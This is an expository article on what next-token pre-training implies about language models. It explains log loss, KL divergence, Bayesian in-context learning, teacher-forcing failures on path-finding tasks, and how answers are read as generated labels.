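# What next-token pre-training implies about a language model's behaviour: the data generation view

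## Next-token prediction and learning from examples in a prompt

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers build one in two broad stages. In pre-training, they adjust the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts well how passages from a very large collection of text continue. In post-training, they adjust the weights further so that the network follows instructions and answers questions. After pre-training alone, if a person types in a few worked examples of a task and then a new case, the network often completes the new case correctly without any change to its weights.

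The data generation view is one explanation of why learning from examples in a prompt works. On this view, pre-training fits the functions that generated the text, and completing the new case amounts to generating more text from a function that suits the examples. Stating this exactly requires a little probability theory, mostly about predicting the next word.

### The probability of a text

Software first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words (Laubrock, 2026, *Represented but misread*). The vocabulary is finite. OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, uses 100,278 distinct tokens, which average 4.79 characters on a standard collection of web pages (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025, *Large language models and the entropy of English*). The training text is called the corpus. Mathematically, it is a large set of token sequences of varying length. The corpus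 for OLMo 2's successor, Olmo 3, contains 5.9 trillion tokens from web pages, academic PDFs, code repositories and other sources (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*).

Write $x_1, \dots, x_T$ for the tokens of a text and $x_{<t}$ for all the tokens before position $t$. The probability of the whole text is then a product of next-token probabilities:

$$p(x_1, \dots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

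This factorisation is an identity, so it holds for any distribution over texts and requires no assumptions about language. One can also recover the next-token probabilities from the probabilities of whole texts, and *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) uses this correspondence to treat the two as the same object. A program that only predicts the next token therefore assigns a probability to every possible document.

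### Log loss and KL divergence

Training needs a score for predictions, and the usual one is log loss: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. Suppose a model meets the sentence "The film was dull", one token per word, and gives the four tokens these (invented) probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Log loss in bits |
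| --- | --- | --- |
| The | 1/8 | 3 |
| film | 1/64 | 6 |
| was | 1/2 | 1 |
| dull | 1/32 | 5 |

The total is 15 bits, or 3.75 per token. Multiplying the probabilities gives 1/32,768, and minus the base-2 logarithm of that is also 15, so adding up the token losses is the same as scoring the whole sentence at once. Pre-training changes the weights to lower this sum over the corpus. Before today's language models existed, Claude Shannon had people guess the next character of a text to estimate how predictable English is. Scheibner and colleagues describe performance at his guessing game as essentially the training objective of these models.

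No model can get the loss down to zero, because text is not fully predictable. Say that after "The film was" the texts of some corpus continue with "dull" half the time and "good" the other half. The best possible forecast gives each word 1/2 and still loses one bit on average. That unavoidable part is the entropy. A model that gives "dull" 1/4 and "good" 3/4 loses about 1.21 bits on average, and the extra 0.21 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between the corpus distribution $p$ and the model's distribution $q$:

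$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log_2 \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Average loss therefore equals entropy plus KL divergence. The entropy depends on the corpus distribution alone, so a model can lower its average loss only by lowering the KL divergence, which is never negative and reaches zero when $q$ and $p$ agree. The order of the two distributions matters (swapping them in the example gives 0.19 bits instead of 0.21). *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical treatment of the subject, notes that the order used in training has a practical advantage, because developers can evaluate the objective from samples of text without knowing $p$.

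Each term in the sum has weight $p(x)$. The support of the distribution is the set of texts with $p(x) > 0$. If a model gives probability zero to a text in the support, its KL divergence is infinite. But the expected loss does not determine how the model should continue an opening that has probability zero under $p$.

### Base models and post-trained models

A base model is a network that has only been pre-trained. Given a question, it produces a plausible continuation, which may be an answer or more questions of the same kind. Post-training turns it into an assistant. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used three steps: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses; preference optimisation, in which it learns to favour the better of two candidate answers; and reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. *Operationalising the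 Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 45 billion tokens for the post-training of the Olmo 3 family, which is less than one per cent of the 5.93 trillion used in the first stage of pre-training.

The boundary between pre-training and post-training is not always sharp, and a model released as a base model may already have had some training in acting as an assistant. Between the main pre-training run and post-training, the Olmo team ran a "midtraining" stage on 100 billion tokens, and deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning to prepare the model for post-training.

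### Examples in a prompt

The text that a user supplies for the model to continue is the prompt. Here is one for sorting film reviews by sentiment:

```
Review: The plot never gets going. Sentiment: negative
Review: I laughed from start to finish. Sentiment: positive
Review: Two hours I will not get back. Sentiment: negative
Review: The whole cast is superb. Sentiment:
```

Each of the first three lines is a demonstration, meaning an input (the review) together with its label ("negative" or "positive"). The review in the last line is the query, and its label is missing. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, write the general format as

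$$[x_1, y_1, o, \; x_2, y_2, o, \; \dots, \; x_n, y_n, o, \; x_{\text{test}}]$$

where the $x_i$ are inputs, the $y_i$ labels, and $o$ a delimiter such as a line break. To get an answer, one looks at which label the model makes most probable as the next token, or lets it generate one.

In-context learning is improvement at a task from material in the prompt, with no change to the weights. The term became common with *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which presented GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. Its few-shot prompts typically contained between 10 and 100 demonstrations, as many as fitted into a window of 2,048 tokens. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with an instruction and no demonstrations, 68.0% with one demonstration, and 71.2% with many. In a footnote, the paper left open whether a model learns a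 new task from the prompt or recognises one that it picked up in training.

Language models can learn from examples in a prompt even though, as a blog post from the Stanford AI Lab points out, they were trained only to predict the next token. Part of the explanation must be that earlier text is informative about later text, often over long distances. Scheibner and colleagues measured the average log loss of four models as the preceding context grew, and on web text it was still falling at around 10,000 characters. One of several possible reasons they discuss is that a whole document shares some unobserved variable, such as its topic, which a predictor can estimate better when it has more of the document. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) bases its statistics on this idea and illustrates it with a scene in a bar. A predictor that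 has only the last few words may continue an order with "three course menu", because it no longer has the text that shows where the scene takes place. The unobserved variable is usually called a latent concept, and it determines which process generated the document.

### Bayes' rule and the posterior predictive

Inferring a hidden process from its output so far is a standard problem in statistics, and Bayes' rule solves it. We assign each candidate process a probability (the prior), multiply it by the probability that this process would have produced the observations, and rescale the results to sum to one (the posterior).

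Take a coin that comes up heads either 20% or 80% of the time, with both cases equally likely at the start. Two tosses give two heads. The 80% coin does that with probability 0.64 and the 20% coin with probability 0.04, so the posterior is about 0.94 for the first and 0.06 for the second. To forecast the third toss, one need not decide which coin it is. One averages the two forecasts using the posterior as weights, and gets 0.94 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.2, or about 0.76. This average is the posterior predictive. For a prompt, with $g$ running over the processes that might have generated it and $y$ standing for the next piece of text, it reads:

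$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_g p(y \mid g, \text{prompt}) \; p(g \mid \text{prompt})$$

In the sentiment prompt, the three demonstrations shift weight towards processes that write a review and then a one-word verdict, and away from those that follow a review with a star rating or the critic's name. More demonstrations usually shift more weight.

Nobody programs this calculation into a language model. Training favours it because of a mathematical fact about log loss, which Feder and Urbanke (2026) state exactly in *Learning Source Structure*. When every training sequence comes from a source drawn afresh from a fixed family, the posterior predictive is the only predictor with the lowest possible expected loss. In their experiment, one small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) trained on coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, and another on coins with any bias between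 0 and 1. On new coins of bias 0.2 or 0.8, the first network's total loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. Exact Bayesian calculation with the two priors gives a difference of 2.290 bits, so the first network had evidently learned to use the fact that only two kinds of coin exist. A corpus of web pages is much messier than a set of coins, though, and training aims at a minimum of the loss but may not reach it.

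### The data generation view

Mao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Data Generation Perspective to the Mechanism of In-Context Learning*, put these pieces together. Their view consists of two claims:

- Pre-training by next-token prediction aims at modelling the data generation function of the corpus.
- Answering a query after some demonstrations is label generation: the model generates the label as the next piece of text, given the query and the demonstrations.

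The same idea applies to both training and use. During training, the network fits the processes that produced reviews, biographies, recipes and source code. At the end of the sentiment prompt, it predicts the next word as it did for every passage in the corpus, and it outputs "positive" because a process that produced the first three lines would probably continue that way.

Mao and colleagues define a data generation function (a generator, for short) as "the underlying hypothesis on textual data generation". It is the theorist's assumption about where text comes from, and in experiments it is the program that produces the artificial data. It need not be the actual cause of a text, which is usually a person writing. They use the word "skill" for each generator a model has acquired, and much of their survey concerns whether a prompt can only select such a skill (skill recognition) or can also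 produce a new one (skill learning).

The survey draws on two existing lines of research. The first is the Bayesian work of Xie and colleagues. The survey adopts their formula for the posterior predictive, with each latent concept corresponding to one generator. In the second, researchers train small networks on artificial tasks, such as fitting linear functions, and check which functions the networks can learn from a prompt. A revised version of the survey appeared in 2025 as *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning*. It deals mainly with classification and acknowledges that controlled experiments on artificial tasks may miss much of what happens in real use.

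As an explanation of what a language model does in use, the view needs more than its two claims. It needs six premises:

1. A set of generators, each with its own probability, can describe the corpus.
2. Training brings the model's distribution close to the distribution of those generators.
3. The label that the user wants is the label that the corpus would contain at that point.
4. The prompt's task is among the learned generators, or the model can build it from them, and the prompt lets the model identify it.
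5. The model's predictions obey the rules of probability, even when the text so far includes its own output.
6. Post-training leaves the fitted distribution recognisable.

Some of these premises appear in the literature as explicit assumptions. Xie and colleagues assume that the model fits the corpus distribution exactly, so that they can study the distribution without analysing the network. They split the premise about the prompt's task into two conditions. "Well-specification" requires the task's concept to belong to the family of concepts behind the corpus. "Distinguishability" requires it to differ enough from every other concept, as measured by KL divergence, to outweigh the noise from stringing unrelated examples together. Their theory covers only the pre-training distribution, not post-training.

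## What it means to fit the process that generated the corpus

Whether pre-training fits "the data generation function" of a corpus depends on what the phrase refers to. The literature uses it, and close variants of it, for three different things:

- the string distribution, which gives every possible text a probability
- a latent-variable model, which is a recipe with unobserved parts that yields a string distribution
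- the real causes of the text, meaning the people who wrote it, what they knew and intended, and the facts they described

For a collection of film reviews, the string distribution gives the probability of every review, including "The film was dull." A latent-variable model might sample a verdict and then sample words that suit it. The real cause of one particular negative review is a critic who watched the film and was bored.

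Mao and colleagues work mostly with latent-variable models. One example is the hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved state changes at random from step to step and each state has its own probabilities for the token it emits. The survey illustrates it with biographies that move from a name (Albert Einstein) to a nationality (German) to an occupation (physicist). Another example is the topic model, in which each topic has its own word frequencies. *Looking beyond the next token* (Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses "true data-generating process" for something closer to the real causes of the text. People usually know the goal of an argument before they choose its words, whereas a language model predicts each word from the ones before it.

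### What the lowest possible loss determines

Expected loss equals entropy plus KL divergence, and the proof is short. With $p$ for the string distribution of the corpus and $q$ for the model's distribution, add and subtract $\log_2 p(x)$ inside the average loss:

$$-\sum_x p(x) \log_2 q(x) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x) + \sum_x p(x) \log_2 \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

To see that the second term on the right, the divergence, cannot be negative, use the fact that $\ln z \le z - 1$, with equality only at $z = 1$. Put $z = q(x)/p(x)$ and let the sums run over the support of $p$. In natural logarithms,

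$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \ln \frac{q(x)}{p(x)} \le \sum_x \big(q(x) - p(x)\big) \le 0$$

The divergence is zero only if $q(x) = p(x)$ for every text in the support.

The same result holds token by token. Since the probability of a text is a product of next-token probabilities, the divergence between the two distributions is a sum over positions:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{t} \sum_{x_{<t}} p(x_{<t}) \; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)$$

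No term is negative, so the total is zero only if the model gives the right next-token probabilities after every opening $x_{<t}$ that can occur. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) derives the equivalent statement that the expected loss at each position is at least the entropy at that position, and equals it only when the model's probabilities match those of the process.

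The lowest possible loss therefore determines every next-token probability on the support, but not the network's weights, its internal computation, or how it continues an opening outside the support. Each opening counts towards the loss in proportion to its probability, so a model can be badly wrong after rare openings and still come close to the minimum. The derivation also concerns the expected loss under $p$, while developers have only a finite sample of text, and a network can reach a very low loss on that sample by memorising it.

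### An urn and a coin that produce the same sequences

Two very different mechanisms can have the same string distribution. An urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, writes down its colour, and returns it together with another ball of that colour. After $r$ red and $b$ black draws, the urn holds $r+1$ red balls and $b+1$ black ones, so the probability that the next ball is red is

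$$\frac{r+1}{r+b+2}$$

Now take a coin with one red side and one black side. Someone chooses its probability of landing red, $\theta$, uniformly between 0 and 1, and then tosses it again and again without changing it. For an observer who sees only the colours, the posterior predictive probability of red after $r$ reds and $b$ blacks is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 \theta^{r+1}(1-\theta)^b \, d\theta}{\int_0^1 \theta^{r}(1-\theta)^b \, d\theta} = \frac{(r+1)!\,b!\,/\,(r+b+2)!}{r!\,b!\,/\,(r+b+1)!} = \frac{r+1}{r+b+2}$$

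which is the formula for the urn. After three reds and one black, each mechanism gives red with probability 4/6. Because the two agree on every next colour, they also agree on every whole sequence. For red, red, black, red, the urn gives 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 × 3/5, or 1/20. The coin gives the integral of $\theta^3(1-\theta)$, which is also 1/20.

A red draw from the urn makes later reds more likely because it adds a red ball, whereas a red toss of the coin has no effect on later tosses and is only evidence about $\theta$. Setting an outcome by hand would reveal this difference, but no number of recorded sequences can. A network therefore gets the same kind of training data from either process. If its loss is as low as possible, it predicts 4/6, and we can describe it equally well as counting balls or as inferring a bias.

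An exact fit matches the distribution over strings. This rules out the many latent-variable models that don't produce that distribution, but leaves all those that do. For instance, a coin known to be fair gives red with probability 1/2 after any sequence, so an exact fit rules it out if the probability of red depends on earlier results. Mao and colleagues write that when each document comes from its own hidden Markov model, next-token training can converge only if the language model's next tokens match that process's transitions. This is right about the predictions, but a model can match them all without containing the same hidden states. The real causes of the text affect training only through the traces they leave in it, and a model can use those traces without representing the causes as they were.

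### What an exact fit does entail

An exact fit doesn't determine a model's mechanism, but it strongly constrains how the model uses context. Riechers and colleagues describe these constraints with predictive states. Two histories belong to the same predictive state if every possible future, however long, has the same probability after one as after the other. In the urn, only the numbers of red and black draws affect these probabilities, so the 16 possible histories of four draws fall into five predictive states, one for each number of reds from zero to four.

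Two histories belong in the same state only if they give the same probabilities for all later tokens, not just the next one. The next ball is red with probability 1/2 after one red and one black, and also after two of each. If that ball is red, the probability of another red becomes 3/5 in the first case and 4/7 in the second. A predictor that treated the two histories alike would then give the wrong probability for at least one of them, so a model with the lowest possible loss must respond to every difference between histories that affects the probability of any later token.

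More context also lowers uncertainty on average. For a stationary process, whose statistics do not depend on position in the sequence, the average entropy of the next token never rises as the context lengthens. In the urn, it starts at 1 bit, falls to 0.918 bits after one draw and 0.874 after two, and approaches 0.721 bits, the average entropy of a coin whose bias is known. Particular histories can still raise the entropy. For example, a red followed by a black brings the forecast back to 1/2 and the entropy back to 1 bit.

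Riechers and colleagues use "in-context learning" to mean this fall in loss within a sequence, which is a broader sense than learning from labelled demonstrations. For several simple artificial processes, they calculated the whole loss curve before training small transformers on sequences from each.

| Process | Rule | Predicted loss as the context grows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biased coin | Independent tosses of one coin | Constant |
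| Golden mean | Never two 1s in a row | Lowest value after one token |
| Even process | An even number of 1s between any two 0s | Approaches its lowest value exponentially |
| Many coins | One coin per sequence, with biases spread between 0 and 1 | The excess over the lowest value roughly halves when the context doubles |

During training, the transformers' measured losses converged to the predicted curves over contexts of up to 100 tokens. Without a marker at the start of each sequence, the transformers failed to fit the first few positions of the many-coins data.

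The many-coins experiment also showed that performance on one source depends on the other sources in the training data. When the researchers tested the network on a fair coin, its loss at first rose with more context. After training on biased coins, the network shifts its estimate toward whichever side comes up first, and for a fair coin that shift is an error. With a uniform prior, the expected loss on a fair coin rises from 1 bit before any toss to about 1.08 bits after one, and it falls again only after more tosses. A model that fits a mixture of sources exactly can therefore, early in a sequence, predict one of them worse than a model that always predicts the mixture's average.

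In another experiment, half the sequences repeated the name "Mr. Dursley" and half repeated "Mr. Wonka", with filler words between mentions. Trained transformers made uncertain predictions for the first mention and confident ones for later mentions. A recurrent network, an older design that reads tokens one at a time and has no attention mechanism for looking back at earlier ones, reached nearly the same loss at each position. The two designs cannot do the task in the same way internally, so this is a small demonstration that fitting the data does not determine the network's mechanism either.

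Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that next-token training puts no pressure on a transformer to compress the history into a summary at each step, even if its predictions are perfect. The transformer can instead look up any earlier token when it needs it.

They also trained transformers on 91 million random taxi routes through Manhattan, taken from earlier work. After next-token training, the model's most probable next turn was legal 100% of the time on routes like those in training. But when two different routes had reached the same intersection with the same destination, the model continued them identically only 65% of the time. A model that fit the street map exactly would do so every time, because the two routes are then in the same predictive state. A model can therefore score perfectly on a test of whether its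 top prediction is legal and still be some way from an exact fit.

### How close training comes on real text

With artificial data, researchers know the entropy and can measure how far a model's loss is from the minimum. Nobody knows the entropy of web text, so the remaining gap is also unknown, but researchers can observe how predictions change during training.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined more than 1,400 training checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. They compared the models' word probabilities with n-gram probabilities, which are estimated by counting how often a word follows the previous n − 1 words. The models' predictions correlated best with word frequency early in training, then with probabilities given one preceding word, and later with probabilities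 given progressively longer sequences. Word frequency, n-gram probability and the similarity in meaning between a word and its context together explained up to 98% of the variance in the models' word probabilities.

A perfect predictor's probabilities would also correlate strongly with n-gram probabilities, because n-gram probabilities are averages of the true probabilities over longer contexts. The 98% therefore does not show that the models had learned only these three regularities. The remaining variance may include exactly the cases that need more than local statistics. But the order of events suggests that training fits short-range regularities first, which becomes a problem if they interfere with the rest.

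### Teacher forcing and the path-finding task

During pre-training, the network predicts each token from the true preceding tokens, even where it would have predicted different ones. Researchers call this teacher forcing. It matches the loss above, in which every opening comes from $p$, and it lets the hardware process all positions of a text at once. When the model is used, it continues from its own output instead. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) formally contrasts the training loss, which checks each next token given a correct prefix, with the evaluation that people care about, which lets the model run and checks only the final answer.

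In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue that on some tasks, teacher forcing fails to produce an accurate next-token predictor, even for the kind of data the model trained on. This differs from the familiar objection that small errors accumulate when next-token models run on their own output.

Their example is a path-finding task. A graph has a central start node with several arms of equal length leading away from it. The prompt lists the edges in random order and names the start and the goal, which is the end of one arm. The answer is the path between them. This is a small case with two arms:

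```
Edges: 66>23  12>40  7>31  12>5  40>7  5>66
Start: 12  Goal: 31
Answer: 12 40 7 31
```

The only hard token is the one after 12, which could be 40 or 5. One can choose by working backwards from the goal, since 31 comes after 7, 7 comes after 40, and 40 is next to the start. All later tokens are easy under teacher forcing. When the network predicts 7, its input already contains the correct 40, so it only needs to find the edge that begins with 40. The same lookup then gives 31. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its trainer.

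The researchers trained several models on 200,000 graphs for each combination of number of arms and arm length. The models included GPT-2 Large, a pre-trained model from 2019, and Mamba, which is not a transformer. On new graphs of the same shape, they found the right path about as often as if they had picked an arm at random. A further test confirmed that the models used the shortcut. The researchers supplied a randomly chosen neighbour of the start as the first step. On graphs with up to ten arms, the models then followed that arm to its end in more than 95% of cases, whether or not it led to the goal.

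Two changes to the training helped. One was to reverse the answer, so that the model writes the path from the goal to the start. In that direction there are no junctions, and, as *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) also notes, a model needs to learn only single steps along edges. The other was "teacherless" training, which replaces the true answer tokens in the input with dummy tokens. The network then has to predict the whole path from the prompt alone, and the shortcut is unavailable. These are the percentages of correct paths for GPT-2 Large:

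| Arms | Nodes per path | Chance | Teacher forcing | Reversed answer | Teacherless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 5 | 50 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 | 20 | 50 | 49.2 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 19.4 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 10.3 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

Teacherless training either succeeded fully or failed completely, and it almost always failed on the smaller models, which were trained from scratch. But where it worked, the network had learned to choose the right arm before writing any of it.

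When Bachmann and Nagarajan trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first step, it still did no better than chance, which suggests that the shortcut does not cause the failure by trapping the network in a bad solution. They argue that predicting the first step requires several backward lookups in sequence, and a single right-or-wrong signal at the end gives almost no guidance about the individual lookups. The later tokens of the path could have supplied that guidance, but they no longer do once the network can predict them by lookup.

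### A failure of the objective or of learning

The loss decomposition shows that the correct solution has the lowest loss. The prompt determines the path completely, so the answer has zero entropy, and a model that solves the task has zero loss on it. A model that guesses the arm and looks up the rest has a loss of 1 bit per answer with two arms and about 3.3 bits with ten. The model fails to learn the correct solution because gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the loss, does not reach the minimum loss.

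Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, reproduced the failure and proved that transformers can represent a solution. Models learned the task in every trial when the question came before the graph and the edges of each arm were kept together and in order. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because with this ordering a model can find the first step by counting back a fixed number of positions from the goal.

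*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) gives a stronger reply. Frydenlund trained small transformers on a constant supply of new graphs, which ruled out memorisation of a fixed training set as the explanation, and at first found the same failure on graphs with only nine nodes. Several modest changes then made the task learnable with teacher forcing still in place. Two of these were hiding some of the preceding tokens and letting the goal be any node on the arm instead of always the last. The lookup shortcut remains available when the goal varies, but some goals are now only a step or two from the start, and a network can learn these easy cases before the harder ones. Training on arms of mixed lengths worked for the same reason. Frydenlund concludes that the original task lacks a way to learn the solution in parts, and that blocking the shortcut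 is unnecessary.

None of these remedies scaled well to more or longer arms. When Frydenlund went back to conditions closer to the original experiment, with a fixed dataset and the question after the graph, varying the goal succeeded in only 3 of 20 trials.

Thankaraj and colleagues changed only the training text and kept the usual loss, except that it ignored one marker token. In some examples, they inserted a later piece of the path before the answer, between special markers. On graphs with five nodes per path, accuracy rose from chance to 100% for 2, 5 and 20 arms, even when the model answered without first writing such a piece. With two arms and ten nodes per path, accuracy stayed near 50% under ordinary generation but reached 91% when the model first generated a piece of the path itself. In the rearranged text, part of the plan sometimes comes before the first step, so its distribution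 of strings differs from the original's and is in that respect closer to how a person would produce the answer.

Where the network stores the graph also matters. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues had the network memorise the edges of a single large graph in its weights, instead of reading a new graph from each prompt. Next-token training then succeeded on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, even when the only path-finding signal was the first step, and accuracy on unseen paths reached 100% in some cases. The network had placed nodes on the same arm close together in its internal representation, which turned a long chain of lookups into something like a comparison of distances. The researchers could not fully explain why it did so.

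Together, these results support the reply that the failure is one of learning. The correct solution minimises the loss, transformers can represent it, and small changes to the data let ordinary training find it. But the objective also influences what a network learns on the way to the minimum. Teoh and colleagues kept the next-token loss and added a second loss that trains the network to predict its own next internal state. With the original 200,000 training graphs, their models solved nearly all test graphs with up to seven arms of seven nodes. *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that a network that computes several steps ahead internally before it outputs a token did substantially better than ordinary next-token models on mazes and Sudoku. The second premise of the data generation view, that training brings the model's distribution close to that of the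 generators, therefore does not follow from the mathematics of the loss and needs evidence for each kind of task.

A low average loss is poor evidence that a model has fit the process that generated the corpus. Suppose one token in a thousand is a hard choice between two options that are equally likely overall, and the earlier text determines which is correct. A model that gives each option a probability of one half on these tokens, and is otherwise perfect, has an average loss only 0.001 bits per token above the minimum.

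It is unclear how often ordinary text contains such choices. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest fiction as a likely case. An author who plans for a traitor to turn out to be a double agent must prepare for it from the first chapter, but a network that already has the first nine chapters as input can predict the revelation without learning how to plan one. They present this as a conjecture and note that they had not shown the failure in very large models or in everyday text generation. Frydenlund expects the failure to be much weaker in complex tasks, which usually contain easier sub-problems to learn from. Teoh and colleagues came closest to a test on ordinary text, training models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. Their additional loss raised average accuracy on standard benchmarks only from 58.8% to 59.2%, and it made next-token prediction slightly worse.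 But most of those benchmarks are short multiple-choice questions, which hardly require a model to plan a long text.

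## Reading a model's answer as a generated label

A conventional classifier has a fixed list of labels. Given a film review, a sentiment classifier outputs one probability for "positive" and one for "negative", and the two sum to one. A language model given the same review followed by "Sentiment:" assigns a probability to every string of tokens that could come next, including "good", "mixed", "4/5" and the opening words of another review. To use these probabilities for classification, someone must decide which strings count as which label.

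An answer in the sense of label generation therefore depends on two things: the model's distribution over strings, $q(s \mid \text{prompt})$, and the evaluator's map from strings to labels. If $S_\ell$ is the set of strings that the evaluator accepts for the label $\ell$, then

$$q(\ell \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{s \in S_\ell} q(s \mid \text{prompt})$$

Training affects only the distribution. The evaluator can change the answer by changing the map, without touching the model.

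Suppose a model continues a review with these probabilities:

| String | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| negative | 0.30 |
| good | 0.25 |
| positive | 0.20 |
| all others | 0.25 |

An evaluator who compares only "positive" and "negative" reads the answer as negative, by 0.30 to 0.20, but one who also counts "good" as positive reads it as positive, by 0.45 to 0.30.

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, point out that the ignored strings cannot change the prediction if their total probability is smaller than the gap between the top two answers. Here the evaluator who accepts two strings ignores 0.50 of the probability, and the gap is only 0.10, so the ignored strings could change the prediction. They still could after the evaluator adds "good", which leaves 0.25 ignored and a gap of 0.15. If all the remaining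 strings were ways of saying "bad", negative would win by 0.55 to 0.45.

Evaluators differ in what they do with these numbers. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) distinguishes the probability of the correct option (0.20 for "positive" in the example) from its probability given that the answer is one of the options (0.40). The probability of an answer several tokens long is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which favours short answers unless the evaluator corrects for length. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), comparing probabilities is more common for models that have only been pre-trained. For post-trained models, the standard method is to let the model write an answer and check whether it matches the expected one, counting an answer in the wrong format as an error.

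### Error among the answers and probability outside them

The log loss on a label splits exactly into a part for each of these problems. Let $b_i$ be the correct probability of candidate answer $i$, let $Q_i$ be the model's probability for it, and let $M$ be the sum of the $Q_i$. Dividing each $Q_i$ by $M$ gives rescaled probabilities $\bar{q}_i$ that sum to one. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, state the identity

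$$\sum_i b_i \log_2 \frac{b_i}{Q_i} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b \,\|\, \bar{q}) - \log_2 M$$

which follows from substituting $Q_i = M \bar{q}_i$. The KL divergence measures error among the candidates, and $-\log_2 M$ is the cost of the probability that lies outside them. If the review in the example is certainly positive, the losses in bits are:

| Strings accepted as positive | $M$ | Error among candidates | Cost of outside probability | Total |
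| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "positive" | 0.50 | 1.322 | 1.000 | 2.322 |
| "positive", "good" | 0.75 | 0.737 | 0.415 | 1.152 |

A model can therefore lower its loss without getting better at the task. If it learned that one of the two label words must come next, but kept the ratio between them at 0.30 to 0.20, its loss would fall by one bit and it would still answer "negative".

Wiegreffe and colleagues saw this separation in six models from the GPT-3 period. Showing the models the answer options from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, without the question raised the average probability on the options from 0% to 67%, while accuracy stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing. Adding the question raised that probability by only 3 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by 12. Two of the models, GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, were most accurate with the prompt format that put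 the least probability on the options.

After many examples, the probability a model puts on invalid answers can fall almost to zero. When Chlon and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 a sequence of 256 random zeros and ones, it put 0.9998 of its probability on those two digits. The probability it put elsewhere accounted for about 0.0003 bits of error, compared with about 0.02 bits from how it split probability between the digits. But instruction tuning alone does not guarantee valid answers. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models pick numbers, found that an instruction-tuned model's probability of replying with a valid bare number ranged from less than 0.0001 to nearly 1, depending on the model and the prompt.

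### Competition between wordings

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) argued that evaluators were underestimating models because a model splits its limited probability among different wordings of the same answer. In one example, the question is what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model may give "whirlpool bath" less probability than "puddle" because it has put most of its probability on "bathtub", which is right but not on the list.

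Their remedy was to divide each answer's probability given the question by its probability after a short stub without the question, such as "the answer is:". A rare phrase like "whirlpool bath" can then score highly if the question makes it much more likely. The resulting score measures how strongly the question and the answer are associated, rather than the probability that the text continues with that answer.

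With the largest GPT-3, the correction raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%, but lowered it on the easier part of another science test from 73.5% to 63.3%. To show that competition between wordings was the cause, the researchers reversed each item in a test of cause and effect, so that the model scored the same sentence after two different openings and wordings could not compete. Plain probability should then be more accurate than on the original test, and for some smaller models it was. For the largest, accuracy fell from 85.2% to 83.6%. The reversed items also read less naturally, which could hide a benefit, so the test is weak evidence either way.

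The correction is less useful for later models. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that it always helped when the prompt did not list the options, but generally hurt the strongest models when the options were listed. When the prompt listed the options and included two demonstrations, competition could have changed at most 5% of instruction-tuned models' predictions. For models that write out their answers, the problem is now mostly in grading, since the grader must recognise "bathtub" as correct.

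### Bias towards frequent labels

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found that GPT-3 favours labels that are frequent in the prompt, labels that appear near its end, and labels that are common words in the pre-training text. On a task with 14 equally frequent topics, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the topics, how often GPT-3 predicted a label correlated with how common the word was on the web (r = 0.67).

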